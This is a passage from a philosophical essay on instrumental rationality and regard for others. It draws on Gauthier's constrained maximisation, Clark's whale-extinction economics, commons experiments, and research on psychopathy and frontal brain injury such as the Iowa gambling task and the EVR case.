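To see how well they have to read each other, put the outcomes on a scale from 0 to 1. A person gets 1 if he exploits someone who cooperates and 0 if someone exploits him. He gets u'' if both cooperate and u' if neither does. For the dyers, u'' is 2/3 and u' is 1/3. Each person meets one partner at random, and three numbers describe the society:

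- r is the share of people who are constrained.
- p is the chance that two constrained people who meet will recognise each other and cooperate.
- q is the chance that a constrained person who meets a straightforward maximiser will wrongly trust him and be exploited.

Everyone can count on u', the result when nobody cooperates. A constrained person has a chance rp of cooperating with another constrained person, which adds u'' − u'. He also has a chance (1 − r)q of trusting a cheat, which costs him u'. His expected payoff is therefore

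u' + rp(u'' − u') − (1 − r)qu'

A straightforward maximiser never gets to cooperate, but he has a chance rq of exploiting a constrained person, which adds 1 − u'. His expected payoff is

u' + rq(1 − u')

Constraint pays if the constrained person's payoff is higher. Cancelling u', moving the loss from misplaced trust to the other side and dividing by rq(u'' − u') gives Gauthier's condition:

p/q > (1 − u')/(u'' − u') + (1 − r)u'/[r(u'' − u')]

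The first term on the right compares what a person gains by cheating with what he gains by cooperating. The second reflects the danger of meeting a cheat, and it grows as constrained people become rarer. If half the population is constrained, the dyers' payoffs make the first term 2 and the second 1. The threshold is then 3, which means constrained people must be more than three times as likely to recognise each other as to fall for a cheat.

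| | p = 0.8, q = 0.2 | p = 0.6, q = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|
| p/q | 4 | 2 |
| Constrained maximiser | 0.433 | 0.383 |
| Straightforward maximiser | 0.400 | 0.433 |

On the lake, an honest dyer would be £100 a year better off than a dishonest one in the first society and £150 worse off in the second. With the same payoffs, the threshold falls as honesty becomes more common, from 11 if one person in ten is constrained to about 2.1 if nine in ten are.

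### The good liar and other objections

The number q is an average, and some people lie much better than average. In the society where p is 0.8 and q is 0.2, a cheat who fools honest people 60% of the time can expect a payoff of 0.533, while honest people get 0.433. He would still do better than they do if he fooled them only a little more than 30% of the time. A cheat this skilled has no selfish reason to become honest, and the mill owner, who once won a town's goodwill by paying for a school roof, may well be one.

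Deception is probably tiring, and most people probably overrate their talent for it, but that gives only bad liars a reason to stop.

The model also treats the number of honest people as fixed. Franssen (1994), in *Constrained maximization reconsidered*, improves Gauthier's argument by allowing for cases in which people are exploited by accident, but objects that it may work only for one rational person who joins a population of rule-followers. In the dyers' case, if p is 0.8 and q is 0.2, constraint is the better choice only where more than a third of the population is constrained. Everyone has reason to become honest above that level and nobody does below it, so rational people could end up in a society where everyone keeps agreements or in one where everyone breaks them.

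Someone who benefits from being disposed to act honestly may still not benefit from a particular honest act. McClennen's *Constrained Maximization and Resolute Choice* discusses Gauthier's claim that under certain conditions it is rational to be disposed to choose fair cooperation over maximising one's own utility. Suppose this disposition has won the other dyer's trust, and he has already paid for his treatment this year. Dumping now would save £1,000. Gauthier held that an act is rational if it expresses a disposition that it is rational to have. This is the problem of plan-worship again, and Gauthier's answer has the same weakness. A disposition to carry out threats may be useful to someone, because others will seldom provoke him. But if someone provokes him anyway, and carrying out the threat would ruin them both, it is hard to believe that he ought to do it.

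According to Uzan-Milofsky, Gauthier had given up several key points of his theory by 1993. He later came to think that he should have started with assurance games, in which each person would rather cooperate as long as the others do, instead of the prisoner's dilemma. That makes cooperation easier to defend, but it leaves out the Fool, who would rather cheat whatever the others do. Uzan-Milofsky also objects that Gauthier's agents accept a standard of impartiality before the bargaining begins, because they pursue mutual advantage even when it conflicts with their own interest. If so, Gauthier has assumed the morality he set out to derive.

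If Gauthier was right, the mill owner has reason to deal honestly with his lawyer, his customers and anyone else whose cooperation he needs. Gauthier thought of society as a "co-operative venture for mutual advantage", a phrase he took from John Rawls. The fish can't join such a venture, and the people downstream can offer the mill owner little beyond not suing him. He could be a perfect constrained maximiser and still poison their wells, as long as he had never agreed not to.

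### An owner who lives off nature

A planner who owns a living resource seems to have a stronger reason to look after it. The essay *Whales for Sale* observes that chickens and cows are in no danger of extinction, and suggests this is because their owners have an interest in keeping them around. Nobody owns whales, so hunters race to kill them before someone else does. The economists James Crutchfield and Arnold Zellner had gone further in 1962, concluding that a sole owner of a fishery would never reduce the fish below the number that gives the largest sustainable catch, however little he cared about the future.

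In *Profit maximization and the extinction of animal species*, the Canadian mathematician Clark (1973) set out conditions under which an owner who wants the greatest possible profit will kill every animal he has.

Suppose a company owns all the whales of one species. The ocean can support K of them, and there are now x. Biologists often assume that such a population grows logistically, which means that each year it gains

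gx(1 − x/K)

Whales multiply at nearly the rate g when they are scarce and not at all when the ocean is full. The population adds the most whales each year when there are K/2 of them, so that number allows the largest catch that the company can take every year without reducing the population.

The company discounts future income at a rate d. If d is 3%, it values £103 next year as much as £100 now, perhaps because it can earn 3% on its money elsewhere. Suppose for the moment that whales cost nothing to catch and that their price never changes.

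The company can leave a whale in the sea or turn it into money. One more living whale raises the yearly growth of the population by g(1 − 2x/K) whales. If this is less than d, the company does better to kill the whale and invest the proceeds. It should therefore go on reducing the population until the two rates are equal:

g(1 − 2x/K) = d

Solving for x gives the most profitable number of whales to keep:

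x = (K/2)(1 − d/g)

Let K be 150,000 and g be 5%. If the company doesn't discount the future, it keeps 75,000 whales. At a discount rate of 3%, it keeps 30,000. At 5% or more, it keeps none, because the whale population can't grow in value as fast as invested money.

Comparing yearly incomes helps explain this. Suppose a whale sells for £1,000 and the company starts with 75,000. It can sell some immediately, invest the money, and each year catch as many whales as the remaining population adds.

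| Whales kept | Whales sold at once | Yearly catch | Yearly income at 3% | Yearly income at 6% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 75,000 | 0 | 1,875 | £1.88 million | £1.88 million |
| 30,000 | 45,000 | 1,200 | £2.55 million | £3.90 million |
| 0 | 75,000 | 0 | £2.25 million | £4.50 million |

If money earns 6%, the company makes more than twice as much by killing every whale and investing the proceeds as by taking the largest sustainable catch, and this income continues forever. The result therefore doesn't depend on the company having a short time horizon, and a family firm that cared about its great-grandchildren's dividends would do the same.

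### What it costs to find the last whale

In reality, whales become harder to catch as they become rarer. Suppose the cost of catching one is £15 million divided by the number alive. Catching a whale then costs £200 when there are 75,000, £500 when there are 30,000, and £1,000 when there are 15,000, which is as much as the whale sells for.

Clark, Clarke and Munro (1979), in *The Optimal Exploitation of Renewable Resource Stocks*, give the rule for this case, which they call the modified golden rule. A living whale now benefits the company in an additional way, by making the others easier to find. If s is the resulting yearly saving in catching costs, divided by the profit on one whale, the company should reduce the population until

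g(1 − 2x/K) + s = d

With these costs, the company keeps about 51,000 whales at a discount rate of 3% and about 33,000 at 6%. It never reduces the population below 15,000, however high the rate, because it would lose money by catching another whale.

This makes extinction much less likely than the simpler calculation suggests. *The Economic Theory of Species Extinction* (Sinn, 1982) shows that if the cost of catching an animal rises without limit as the species dwindles, the most profitable plan always leaves some alive. Extinction is generally profitable only if the price exceeds the cost of catching even the last animal. That may be true of species that crowd together. The Peruvian anchovy, for example, forms shoals so dense that it can stay easy to catch even when few are left.

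High costs don't protect a species that needs a minimum population to survive. Cropper (1988) finds in *A Note on the Extinction of Renewable Resources* that if such a species starts with a small enough population, the owner profits most by harvesting it to extinction, whatever the discount rate, because waiting for a few survivors to multiply takes too long to be worthwhile.

The price may also fall when the company sells tens of thousands of whales at once. *The Optimal Extinction of a Renewable Natural Resource* (Cropper, Weinstein and Zeckhauser, 1979) studies cases in which the benefit of a harvest isn't proportional to its size. It finds that in these cases, when the discount rate is above the species' growth rate, extinction is the best plan only if the population is already small.

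Evidence from real fisheries is more encouraging than Clark's result. *Economics of overexploitation revisited* (Grafton, Kompas and Hilborn, 2007) studied four fisheries, including one for orange roughy, a slow-growing, long-lived fish. In all four, the stock that would maximize discounted profits was larger than the stock that would give the largest sustainable catch. The University of Washington's *Contrarian approach could mean more fish* (2007) presents this as contrary to Clark's 1973 work and quotes the researchers as saying that secure harvesting rights would let fishers benefit from rebuilding stocks.

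Clark and several colleagues replied in 2010 that extinction can still be profitable in the kind of model the researchers used. If doubling both the fishing effort and the number of fish would more than double the catch, it never pays to fish a species to extinction. Otherwise, some combination of prices, costs and discount rates makes it pay, at least if the fish can recover from any number above zero. For one of their fisheries, the researchers themselves had estimated that doubling both would exactly double the catch, which is the boundary between the two cases. Both sides may be right, since conservation could pay in the four fisheries the researchers studied without paying everywhere, and Clark and his colleagues showed only that extinction can be profitable, not that it often is.

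### The commons

Most people who worry about greed and nature have in mind the story from "The Tragedy of the Commons", a 1968 essay by the biologist Garrett Hardin. It describes a pasture open to every herder in the area. A herder who adds a cow gets all the profit from it, while all the herders share the cost of overgrazing. So each herder keeps adding cows until the pasture is ruined.

*The "Commons" Discourse on Marine Fisheries Resources* argues that Hardin was a latecomer. Economists had already been urging governments to limit entry to fisheries, and by 1966 coastal nations had well-established control over fishing within twelve miles of their shores. Hardin was mainly interested in population growth, and he used the pasture to argue for limits on "human breeding".

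His herders fail for a different reason than Clark's company. If anyone may hunt the whales, a hunter who spares one gains nothing, because somebody else will kill it. With the catching costs described above, new hunters keep arriving until only 15,000 whales are left and nobody makes a profit. A sole owner would keep at least twice as many at either discount rate. If whales cost nothing to catch, the hunters kill them all, even if no hunter discounts the future.

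Berck (1979), in *Open Access and Extinction*, finds that when anyone can hunt, extinction depends entirely on how the smallest population worth hunting compares with the smallest that can survive. If a whale population can't survive below 20,000, it will die out even if hunters stop when 15,000 are left.

No single hunter could do better by stopping alone, but the hunters would all be richer if they could agree to hold back, so each has a selfish reason to support a quota with inspectors and fines. The company that kills its whales has no such reason, because it has no rivals and has correctly predicted what will happen, so a quota would only make it poorer.

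### Commons in the laboratory

The economic models assume that people pursue their own interests effectively. Ostrom, Walker and Gardner (1992), in *Covenants with and without a Sword*, tested how people actually treat a shared resource by having groups of eight play a game for money over many rounds. In the most tempting version, each person received 25 tokens a round and divided them between a private investment, which paid 5 cents per token, and the shared resource.

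If the group put X tokens into the shared resource, it earned 23X − 0.25X² cents, which the members divided in proportion to what each had put in. Since each token could have earned 5 cents elsewhere, the group's real gain was 18X − 0.25X². This gain peaks at 324 cents, when the group puts in 36 tokens. But if seven people put in 8 tokens each, the eighth does best to put in 8 as well. Eight selfish players who reason correctly will therefore put in 64 tokens and gain only 128 cents, about 40% of the maximum.

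People who couldn't communicate did even worse, gaining only about a fifth of the maximum. Rational selfishness doesn't explain this, since they would have earned more on average if they had all been selfish and calculated better.

Talking helped a great deal. Groups that met once to discuss the problem gained a little over half of the maximum, and groups that could talk repeatedly gained nearly three quarters. Their agreements were not binding, and each member still chose in private. Ostrom's Nobel lecture, *Beyond Markets and States*, notes that this improvement contradicts game theory's prediction that unenforceable promises make no difference.

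The power to fine each other was much less useful on its own. It raised the gain to over a third of the maximum, but the fines and the fees for imposing them reduced that to less than a tenth. Groups that talked and then chose to set up their own system of fines did best, keeping about nine tenths of the maximum after paying for it. In a later experiment, *Swords without covenants do not lead to self-governance*, agreements worked well, but fines did not increase cooperation, whether or not people could also make agreements.

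These people behaved rather like Gauthier's constrained maximisers, since they mostly kept agreements that they could have broken. But we can't tell why from the yields. In a game of many rounds, a selfish person may keep an agreement so that it lasts into the next round, while others may keep it because they think cheating is wrong. Researchers have run related games with people and systems whose concern for others is in doubt, including psychopathic offenders and language models.

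The experiments give no evidence about whether Clark's company would kill its whales, because the shared resource was fully restored at the start of each round. Nobody could profit by using it up and investing the money elsewhere.

### Whether the exterminator is rational

If money earns 6%, an owner who cares equally about every future year will do best to kill the whales, because she can leave her grandchildren a fund that pays more every year than the whales ever would. A critic could fault the company's 6% discount rate if it came only from the owner's impatience, which may be an instance of the bias towards the near that Parfit discussed.

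Whales could also become more valuable than she expects, and she can't bring them back once they're gone. If she expected their price to rise by 3% a year, and they cost nothing to catch, she would keep 30,000 of them even at a discount rate of 6%. This is a good reason for caution, but only as a way to protect an investment, and it disappears if she has solid evidence that the price won't rise.

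Suppose instead that she values living whales for their own sake, so that each one is worth £30 a year to her just for being alive. This is 3% of its price, and with free catching the rule becomes

g(1 − 2x/K) + 3% = d

At a discount rate of 6%, she again keeps 30,000 whales. The calculation gives the same result whether she loves whales or has a hunch about the whale market, and it also works if she assigns them no value. An economist can tell her how many whales to keep once she says what they are worth to her, but not whether she has valued them correctly.

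Gauthier and Clark therefore do not settle the full claim. An instrumentalist can say that the owner who kills every whale is rational, because she has done what best serves her ends. Someone who thinks that the survival of a species gives everyone a reason to protect it can accept the mathematics and still say that she has ignored that reason. Clark's result does make it harder to hold that anyone who plans far enough ahead will find it profitable to look after nature. If the whales breed slowly enough and are easy enough to catch, a critic who calls their owner irrational will have to argue that they matter for some reason other than her profits.

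## Clinical evidence: psychopathy and frontal brain injury

The mill owner and the owner of the whales are invented characters, so their skill at planning is stipulated. Among real people, psychopaths seem to come closest to the indifferent planner. Psychopathy is a personality disorder that involves antisocial behaviour, shallow emotions, and a lack of empathy and guilt. Wonderly, in *Psychopathy, Agency, and Practical Reason*, says that psychopaths don't usually have delusions or compulsions, that they typically do at least averagely well on intelligence tests, and that many are skilled at manipulating others. They know that they can go to prison for theft and assault, and they sometimes restrain themselves for that reason. If some of them also reason well about what to do, a Humean can cite them as real examples instead of relying on an imagined coherent Caligula.

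Wonderly also repeats a story from the Canadian psychologist Robert Hare. A psychopath on his way to a party decided to pick up some beer, but realised he had forgotten his wallet. He didn't feel like walking back, so he found a heavy piece of wood and robbed the nearest petrol station, seriously injuring the attendant. Like Mary, who climbed an electric fence for an apple, he chose a terrible way to get something ordinary, whereas the mill owner would have gone home for the wallet.

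### What the checklist measures

Researchers usually identify psychopaths with Hare's Psychopathy Checklist-Revised (PCL-R). As Jurjako and Malatesti explain in *Instrumental rationality in psychopathy* (2016), a trained clinician interviews the person, studies his records, and scores him 0, 1 or 2 on each of 20 items, for a maximum of 40. North American researchers usually count anyone who scores 30 or more as a psychopath, while Europeans often use 25. Wonderly puts the average person's score at about 4 and says psychopaths make up less than 1% of the population.

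Several items fit the mill owner, such as callousness, lack of remorse and manipulativeness. Four others do not, because he isn't impulsive or irresponsible, controls his behaviour, and has realistic long-term goals. Another four cover childhood behavioural problems, juvenile delinquency, committing a variety of crimes, and having a conditional release from prison revoked. If he scored zero on these eight items, he could get at most 24 points. Two more items cover promiscuity and a string of short marriages, so a long and faithful marriage would lower his maximum to 20. He would therefore not count as a psychopath by either standard, even if he poisoned every well in the county.

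This makes it hard to learn from psychopaths whether callous people plan badly. Suppose half of the checklist's 40 points measured callousness, the other half measured recklessness, and the two traits were unrelated in the general population. Anyone who scored 30 would have at least 10 points for recklessness, because callousness could supply at most 20. A researcher would find these people both more callous and more reckless than ordinary citizens, but only because the checklist had selected them for both traits.

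Most studies also recruit psychopaths from prisons and secure hospitals. Wonderly notes that some psychopaths avoid prosecution and occasionally become rich and powerful, but a study of prisoners will miss them. If good planners are less likely to get caught, these studies will make psychopaths look worse at planning than they are.

### Killing for a purpose

Studies of homicide suggest that psychopathic offenders are more calculating than other offenders. In 2002 Michael Woodworth and Stephen Porter published a study of 125 Canadian offenders who had killed someone. They called a killing instrumental if the offender killed to get something, such as money, and reactive if he lashed out when provoked. About 93% of the killings by psychopaths were mainly instrumental, compared with 48% of those by other offenders.

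*A Link between Psychopathy Affect and Instrumentality in Homicide* (2022) compares 130 instrumental homicides, 219 reactive ones and 103 mixed ones. The instrumental killers scored higher than the reactive killers on the checklist's emotional items, especially callousness and lack of remorse. If anything, they scored lower on the items about antisocial behaviour, but the evidence for that difference was weak. Calculated killing thus seems to be associated with the emotional coldness of psychopaths rather than with their long histories of antisocial behaviour.

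But an instrumental crime can still be stupid, as the robbery for beer money was. Blair, Morton and colleagues (2006) say that people with psychopathy often commit impulsive, poorly planned crimes that are likely to get them caught, and that they show little concern for how their actions affect others or even themselves. This is compatible with the homicide studies, because someone may coolly use violence to get what he wants now without thinking about his own future.

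### A card game with falling odds

Laboratory tasks can show more precisely how psychopaths pursue their own interests. In 1957 the psychologist David Lykken had people work through a "mental maze" with 20 decision points. At each one they chose among four levers. Only one lever moved them forward, and one of the other three gave them an electric shock. Psychopaths were slower than other people to learn to avoid the shocks.

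Joseph Newman, Mark Patterson and David Kosson designed a card game in 1987 that tests whether people know when to quit. Each player starts with 10 chips that are worth money, and may play as many cards as he likes from a pack of 100. A face card or an ace wins him a chip, and a number card costs him one. The odds start out in his favour, but the chance of losing rises by ten percentage points after every ten cards. If nine of the first ten cards win, eight of the next ten, and so on down to none of the last ten, his chips will rise and fall like this:

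| Cards played | Chips |
|---|---|
| 0 | 10 |
| 10 | 18 |
| 20 | 24 |
| 30 | 28 |
| 40 | 30 |
| 50 | 30 |
| 60 | 28 |
| 70 | 24 |
| 80 | 18 |
| 90 | 10 |
| 100 | 0 |

A player should stop after 40 or 50 cards, because he will lose everything if he plays the whole pack. Psychopathic offenders tended to keep playing longer than other offenders, even as their losses mounted. But in another version of the game, where players had to pause before each choice and could see their net earnings, psychopaths did as well as everyone else.

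In *Passive Avoidance Learning in Psychopathic and Nonpsychopathic Offenders*, Newman and Kosson had already tested 60 prisoners on a different task, which required them to learn when to respond and when to hold back, with money at stake. Arnett, Smith and Newman (1997) conclude from this line of research that psychopaths have trouble avoiding fines mainly when they can also win money. When they only had to avoid punishment, they did as well as other people. Newman's explanation is that a psychopath who has started to pursue a reward keeps his attention on it and is less likely to stop and think after a loss.

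Later results are less clear. *Cool and Hot Executive Function Impairments in Violent Offenders* (2013) compares violent offenders with psychopathy, violent offenders without it, and non-offenders on a similar task. Both groups of offenders tended to respond more often than non-offenders when they should have held back, but the difference fell just short of statistical significance. This result therefore doesn't clearly show a deficit, let alone one specific to psychopathy.

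Oba, Katahira and Ohira (2019), in *The Effect of Reduced Learning Ability on Avoidance in Psychopathy*, tested 43 students in one experiment and 55 in another. Students with more psychopathic traits won and lost about as much as the others. However, a mathematical model of their choices suggested that when they were trying to avoid losses, they adjusted their expectations less after better-than-expected outcomes. The study gives some reason to doubt that callous people always learn badly, though students with some psychopathic traits are very different from psychopathic prisoners.

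### Whether psychopaths neglect the means to their ends

In *Moral unreason*, the philosopher Heidi Maibom (2005) used results like Newman's to argue that psychopaths are irrational even by instrumental standards. Maibom was defending rationalists, who think that morality is part of practical reason, against sentimentalists, who say that psychopaths reason perfectly well and are immoral only because they lack the right emotions.

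In her argument from the learning tasks, Maibom applies the instrumental rule to means within a person's power. A player in Newman's card game wants to win money and has to learn when to stop to do so. Psychopaths learn this badly, and Maibom concludes that they don't will the means to their own ends. She adds that they are impulsive and overestimate their abilities, which makes it harder for them to fit their intentions to the consequences they could foresee.

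Jurjako and Malatesti object that a person can fail at a task without being irrational. If a woman tries to save her friend by shooting his attacker but accidentally hits the friend, her intention was still reasonable. Doing worse than most people doesn't make someone irrational either. A blind man who can't pick out ripe apples by colour may sensibly choose them by taste.

They argue that the crucial question is whether psychopaths know about the means they fail to take. They imagine a colour-blind woman who has to respond to yellow circles and ignore red squares on a green screen. She does well because she can't see the squares. When the experimenter reverses the rule, she makes more mistakes than other people, but she isn't irrational, since she can't see the squares she is now supposed to respond to.

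They think that psychopaths are in a similar position, and that both leading theories of psychopathy support this. According to Newman's theory, psychopaths don't notice that the odds have changed because their attention is fixed on winning. According to James Blair's, they have trouble forming the emotional associations that mark some options as bad. On either theory, the problem arises before they decide what to do. A study of rats, *Punishment insensitivity emerges from impaired contingency detection* (Jean-Richard-dit-Bressel, Ma and colleagues, 2019), suggests that this sort of explanation is possible. It found that some rats failed to avoid punishment because they hadn't detected what caused it, not because they disliked it less or wanted rewards more.

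Recordings of brain activity fit the same explanation. When people make an error, the brain usually produces a quick, automatic response, then a slower one that accompanies conscious recognition of the mistake. Inti Brazil and his colleagues found a normal early response but an abnormal later one in violent offenders with psychopathy. Jurjako and Malatesti infer that these offenders were less aware of their errors, and so less able to correct them on purpose.

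Maibom could reply that the information was available to the players, since they used it when the game made them pause. Jurjako and Malatesti answer that the pause changes the task by making players deliberately attend to their losses, whereas in the original game their attention had to shift by itself. Using the information after a pause doesn't make the players irrational for not using it in the original game, just as a blind man isn't irrational because he would have acted differently if he could see.

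That comparison is too generous, because a blind man can't restore his sight by waiting, whereas a psychopathic gambler who had noticed that he did better after a pause could decide to pause before every card. If he knew this and still didn't do it, he would be neglecting a means to his end. But in Newman's experiment the rules imposed the pause, so we don't know whether any of the players would have chosen it. Jurjako and Malatesti are right that the results don't establish instrumental irrationality, and they sensibly suggest asking psychopaths during the tasks what they have noticed.

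Psychopaths fall short of situational awareness if they overlook their losses, and they plan badly if they notice the losses and keep playing. On either explanation, the players who did badly in the card game are not the aware and competent planners that the full claim is about.

The philosopher Jeanette Kennett, who relies more on how psychopaths live, argues that they are at best instrumentally rational in the short term. According to Wonderly, Kennett describes a psychopath who may plan to become a professional athlete and decide later the same day to become a doctor, without the skills for either career or any plan to acquire them. Kennett also thinks that psychopaths use means out of all proportion to their ends, as the man who wanted beer did. In Bratman's terms, the would-be athlete violates the norm of stability, and he may also violate means-end coherence if he keeps the goal long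 enough.

Kennett's examples are better evidence of irrationality than the card games, because overlooking a cue on a screen is a smaller failure than changing careers twice a day. But impulsivity and a lack of realistic long-term goals are on the checklist, so psychopaths live this way partly by definition. The examples show that many callous people also plan badly, but not that their callousness has anything to do with it.

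### The neighbour's water

Kennett allows that psychopaths may be good at pursuing short-term goals. *Diminished cooperativeness of psychopaths in a prisoner's dilemma game yields higher rewards* (Mokros, Menner and colleagues, 2008) compared 24 psychopathic patients from two secure hospitals in Germany with 24 men from the general population, using a game in which players could pursue such goals. The two groups were similar in age and verbal intelligence.

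Noll, Endrass and colleagues (2012), in *A Comparison of Professional Traders and Psychopaths*, describe the game and repeat it with 28 bank traders. Each player imagines a 40-day water shortage. Every day, he can collect only his own ration or cheat by taking his neighbour's as well. If neither cheats, each gets 5 litres. If only one cheats, he gets 8 litres and the other gets nothing. If both cheat, each gets 1 litre. The neighbour is a computer program that cheats only after the player has cheated twice in a row, and stops as soon as the player does.

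A player who never cheats ends up with 200 litres. A player who cheats every day gets 8 litres on each of the first two days and 1 litre a day after that, for a total of 54. The best selfish strategy is to cheat every other day, so that the program never retaliates, and then to cheat on both of the last two days, which brings in 263 litres. A skilful indifferent planner would try to find this strategy.

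| | Psychopathic patients | Men from the general population | Bank traders |
|---|---|---|---|
| Players | 24 | 24 | 28 |
| Cheated at least once | 10 | 2 | 22 |
| Average days of cheating | 4.4 | 0.2 | 12.3 |
| Average water for the player | 204.9 litres | 200.2 litres | 201.9 litres |
| Average water for the neighbour | 181.2 litres | 199.2 litres | 148.2 litres |

The odds of cheating at least once were nearly eight times as high for the psychopaths as for the men from the general population. Selfishness gave the psychopaths only a small advantage in this game. They collected about 2% more water on average, and when Noll and colleagues compared all three groups, the differences in the players' own totals narrowly missed statistical significance. The psychopaths gained about 5 of the 63 extra litres that the best strategy would have brought them, and 14 of the 24 never cheated.

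The most successful patient collected 232 litres, about half of the possible gain from cheating, and nobody finished with less than 187. So none of these men cheated as recklessly as Kennett's examples might suggest, and at least one was fairly good at exploiting his neighbour. But the game was easier than life. It lasted 40 turns, the player saw his results after each one, and his neighbour forgave him as soon as he stopped cheating. The neighbour was also a program that played with him every day however much he cheated, whereas Gauthier's honest people would have avoided such a man.

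The traders cheated more often than the psychopaths and took far more from their neighbours, but didn't end up with more water. They cheated so often that the program retaliated. Noll and colleagues suggest that the traders cared more about beating the neighbour than about how much water they had. If so, they weren't indifferent to him, since they would give up water to make him worse off, as the spiteful mill owner would. They also weren't especially good at beating him. Their lead averaged 54 litres, while the strategy that brings in 263 litres also produces the largest possible lead, 168 litres.

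These results may not show how much the participants cared about other people, because the water was imaginary and the neighbour was a program. A kind person who kept this in mind could have cheated with a clear conscience. Rilling, Glenn and colleagues (2007), in *Neural Correlates of Social Cooperation and Non-Cooperation as a Function of Psychopathy*, scanned the brains of 30 people as they played a repeated prisoner's dilemma with human partners. Those with higher psychopathy scores, especially the men, cheated more often. But Noll and colleagues mention a 1976 study by Cathy Widom in which psychopaths cooperated as much as everyone else.

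### Whether only feeling is missing

Shaun Nichols, a sentimentalist, thinks that psychopaths can reason well enough and that their moral failings come from a lack of emotion. His main evidence is a test of whether people distinguish moral rules from conventions. Most children of about four say that wearing pyjamas to school is wrong only because the school forbids it, but that pulling someone's hair would be wrong even if the teacher allowed it. In a study of British prisoners, Blair found that psychopaths, unlike other prisoners, didn't draw this distinction. Since young children and many people with severe cognitive disabilities pass the test, Nichols argues that the psychopaths can't have failed it for lack of intelligence.

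As Levy (2014) points out in *Psychopaths and blame*, the psychopaths in Blair's study tended to say that breaches of convention, like moral offences such as hair-pulling, would be wrong whatever the authorities said. Blair suspected that they were trying to look reformed in the hope of an early release. A later team removed this incentive by telling prisoners that exactly half of the offences on a list were wrong regardless of the rules, and psychopaths then sorted them as well as other prisoners did. Levy objects that the new test asked them what most people would think, which someone could work out without agreeing, as an anthropologist might learn the taboos of a foreign village.

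The test is therefore weak evidence that psychopaths don't know right from wrong. But even if Nichols is right about their emotions, it doesn't follow that their reason is intact. Zarpentine argues that what psychopaths lack is emotional, not rational, that some of them may therefore be fully rational, and that perfectly rational people need not agree about what they have reason to do. This assumes that one fault can't be both emotional and rational. Fear and sympathy may help people recognise reasons, as Maibom and Kennett suggest, in which case someone without these emotions could miss reasons that everyone else sees. A Humean would reply that there was no reason to miss. Studies of psychopaths can't settle this disagreement, because both sides can agree about everything a psychopath feels and does.

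Psychopaths also probably don't fully understand what they do to other people. Hare interviewed a rapist who was puzzled by his victims' fear. The man said he had been scared himself and hadn't found it unpleasant. Levy thinks that psychopaths have trouble with "mental time travel", the ability to imagine oneself in one's own past and future, and therefore don't properly understand what a person is or why persons matter. If Levy is right, a psychopath knows that he is hurting someone but doesn't fully understand what his victim loses.

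The man Hare interviewed would then disregard his victims partly out of ignorance, because the word "frightened" apparently meant something different to him than it did to them. The mill owner is a better example of an indifferent planner, because he can imagine perfectly well what it is like to be ill from bad water and would hate it to happen to him.

### The patient who could plan on paper

Some patients with frontal brain damage show a different pattern. In 1985 Paul Eslinger and Antonio Damasio described a patient they called EVR, a successful accountant who had a brain tumour removed at 35. The tumour and the operation damaged his ventromedial prefrontal cortex, the lower middle part of the frontal lobes. Afterwards he still scored well above average on intelligence tests, but he lost several jobs, went into business with a man others had warned him about, and went bankrupt. He also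 divorced twice. He could spend hours choosing a restaurant, comparing menus and seating and driving past each one to see how busy it was.

In 1991 Jeffrey Saver and Damasio tested whether EVR had lost the knowledge he needed to run his life. They asked him to suggest solutions to awkward social situations, predict the consequences of actions, and describe the steps to a goal, such as making friends in a new neighbourhood. On these tasks and a standard test of moral reasoning, he did as well as healthy people, and sometimes better. Damasio later recalled that EVR listed plenty of good options in one session, then said he still wouldn't know what to do.

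EVR's test answers show that he could describe a good plan, but his life suggests that he could seldom choose one and follow it. Describing a plan, as a language model does when it writes a business plan on request, isn't enough for planning in Carlsmith's sense. So EVR isn't a counterexample to the full claim, as he would be if he planned superbly and was still irrational. The claim's defenders can say that he lacks the skill they think rationality consists in.

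His case makes it harder to judge an agent's rationality by the plans it can describe. He was well aware of possible consequences, at least in problems about imaginary people, but he couldn't reliably use that awareness in his own life.

Other patients with damage in this region failed to use what they knew in a much simpler task. In a 1994 study, Edmund Rolls and his colleagues had them learn which responses earned points, and then reversed the rule. Jurjako and Malatesti quote the researchers' report that patients usually noticed at once, saying things like "they've switched!", but kept giving the old response, and that some told themselves what to do and still couldn't do it.

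This is better evidence of instrumental irrationality than anything in the studies of psychopaths. The patients apparently wanted the points and knew how to get them, but did something else, rather like Broome's man who sings on the windowsill of a burning hotel. They were choosing between responses, and their choices didn't follow their own judgement about how to get what they wanted. One could object that they couldn't stop their hands from moving, and so were no more irrational than someone with a tremor, but a tremor wouldn't pick out the response that used to earn points.

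Psychopaths may fail for a different reason than patients with frontal brain injury. Although researchers have found signs of abnormality in the same region of psychopaths' brains, the two groups behave differently. The patients become more prone to lash out when frustrated, whereas psychopaths also use violence to get what they want. Jurjako and Malatesti discuss no study in which a psychopath said that the rule had changed and then ignored the change.

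### Four decks of cards

Antoine Bechara, Damasio and their colleagues developed the Iowa gambling task to reproduce EVR's difficulties in the laboratory. A player makes 100 choices from four decks of cards, using play money. The decks pay as follows for every ten cards:

| Deck | Winnings | Losses | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | $1,000 | $1,250, in five parts | −$250 |
| B | $1,000 | $1,250, all at once | −$250 |
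| C | $500 | $250, in several small parts | +$250 |
| D | $500 | $250, all at once | +$250 |

Healthy players usually start by sampling all the decks and gradually move to C and D. Patients with ventromedial damage kept returning to A and B, which pay more per card but lose money in the long run. In some studies, psychopaths have also done worse on the task than other people.

Damasio explained this with his somatic marker hypothesis, the idea that bodily feelings steer people away from bad options. In 1997 his group reported that healthy players began sweating slightly when they were about to reach for a bad deck, and began to avoid those decks before they could say what was wrong with them. The patients didn't sweat in advance. Three of the six patients eventually worked out which decks were bad but kept choosing them.

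If this is right, good planning depends on feelings. That would support Maibom and Kennett's view that an emotional deficit can damage practical reason. This dependence would be less of a problem for the mill owner, who could have every feeling that prudence requires, including dread of a lawsuit, and still feel nothing for the town.

But the experiment may not support the hypothesis. In 2004 Tiago Maia and James McClelland repeated the task with healthy people and asked them much more detailed questions about each deck. They found that players who chose well could nearly always say which decks were better, and often knew this before they acted on it consistently. The earlier researchers had asked broader questions and may have missed knowledge their players already had. If people know which decks are good, we don't need an unconscious bodily signal to explain their choices.

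Maia and McClelland also offered a simpler explanation of the patients' choices. Decks A and B begin with a run of large wins, so everyone has reason to prefer them at first and must later abandon that preference, which Rolls's patients couldn't do. In 2005 Lesley Fellows and Martha Farah tested this explanation by rearranging the cards so that the losses in the bad decks came early. Patients with ventromedial damage then did as well as healthy people.

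That result makes it unlikely that these patients are simply insensitive to future consequences, as Bechara and Damasio had suggested. They could choose what was better in the long run when they hadn't first learned to do otherwise. The result doesn't explain why EVR took hours to choose a restaurant, and the gambling task may capture only a small part of what went wrong in his life.

### Whether planning, prudence and regard for others come apart

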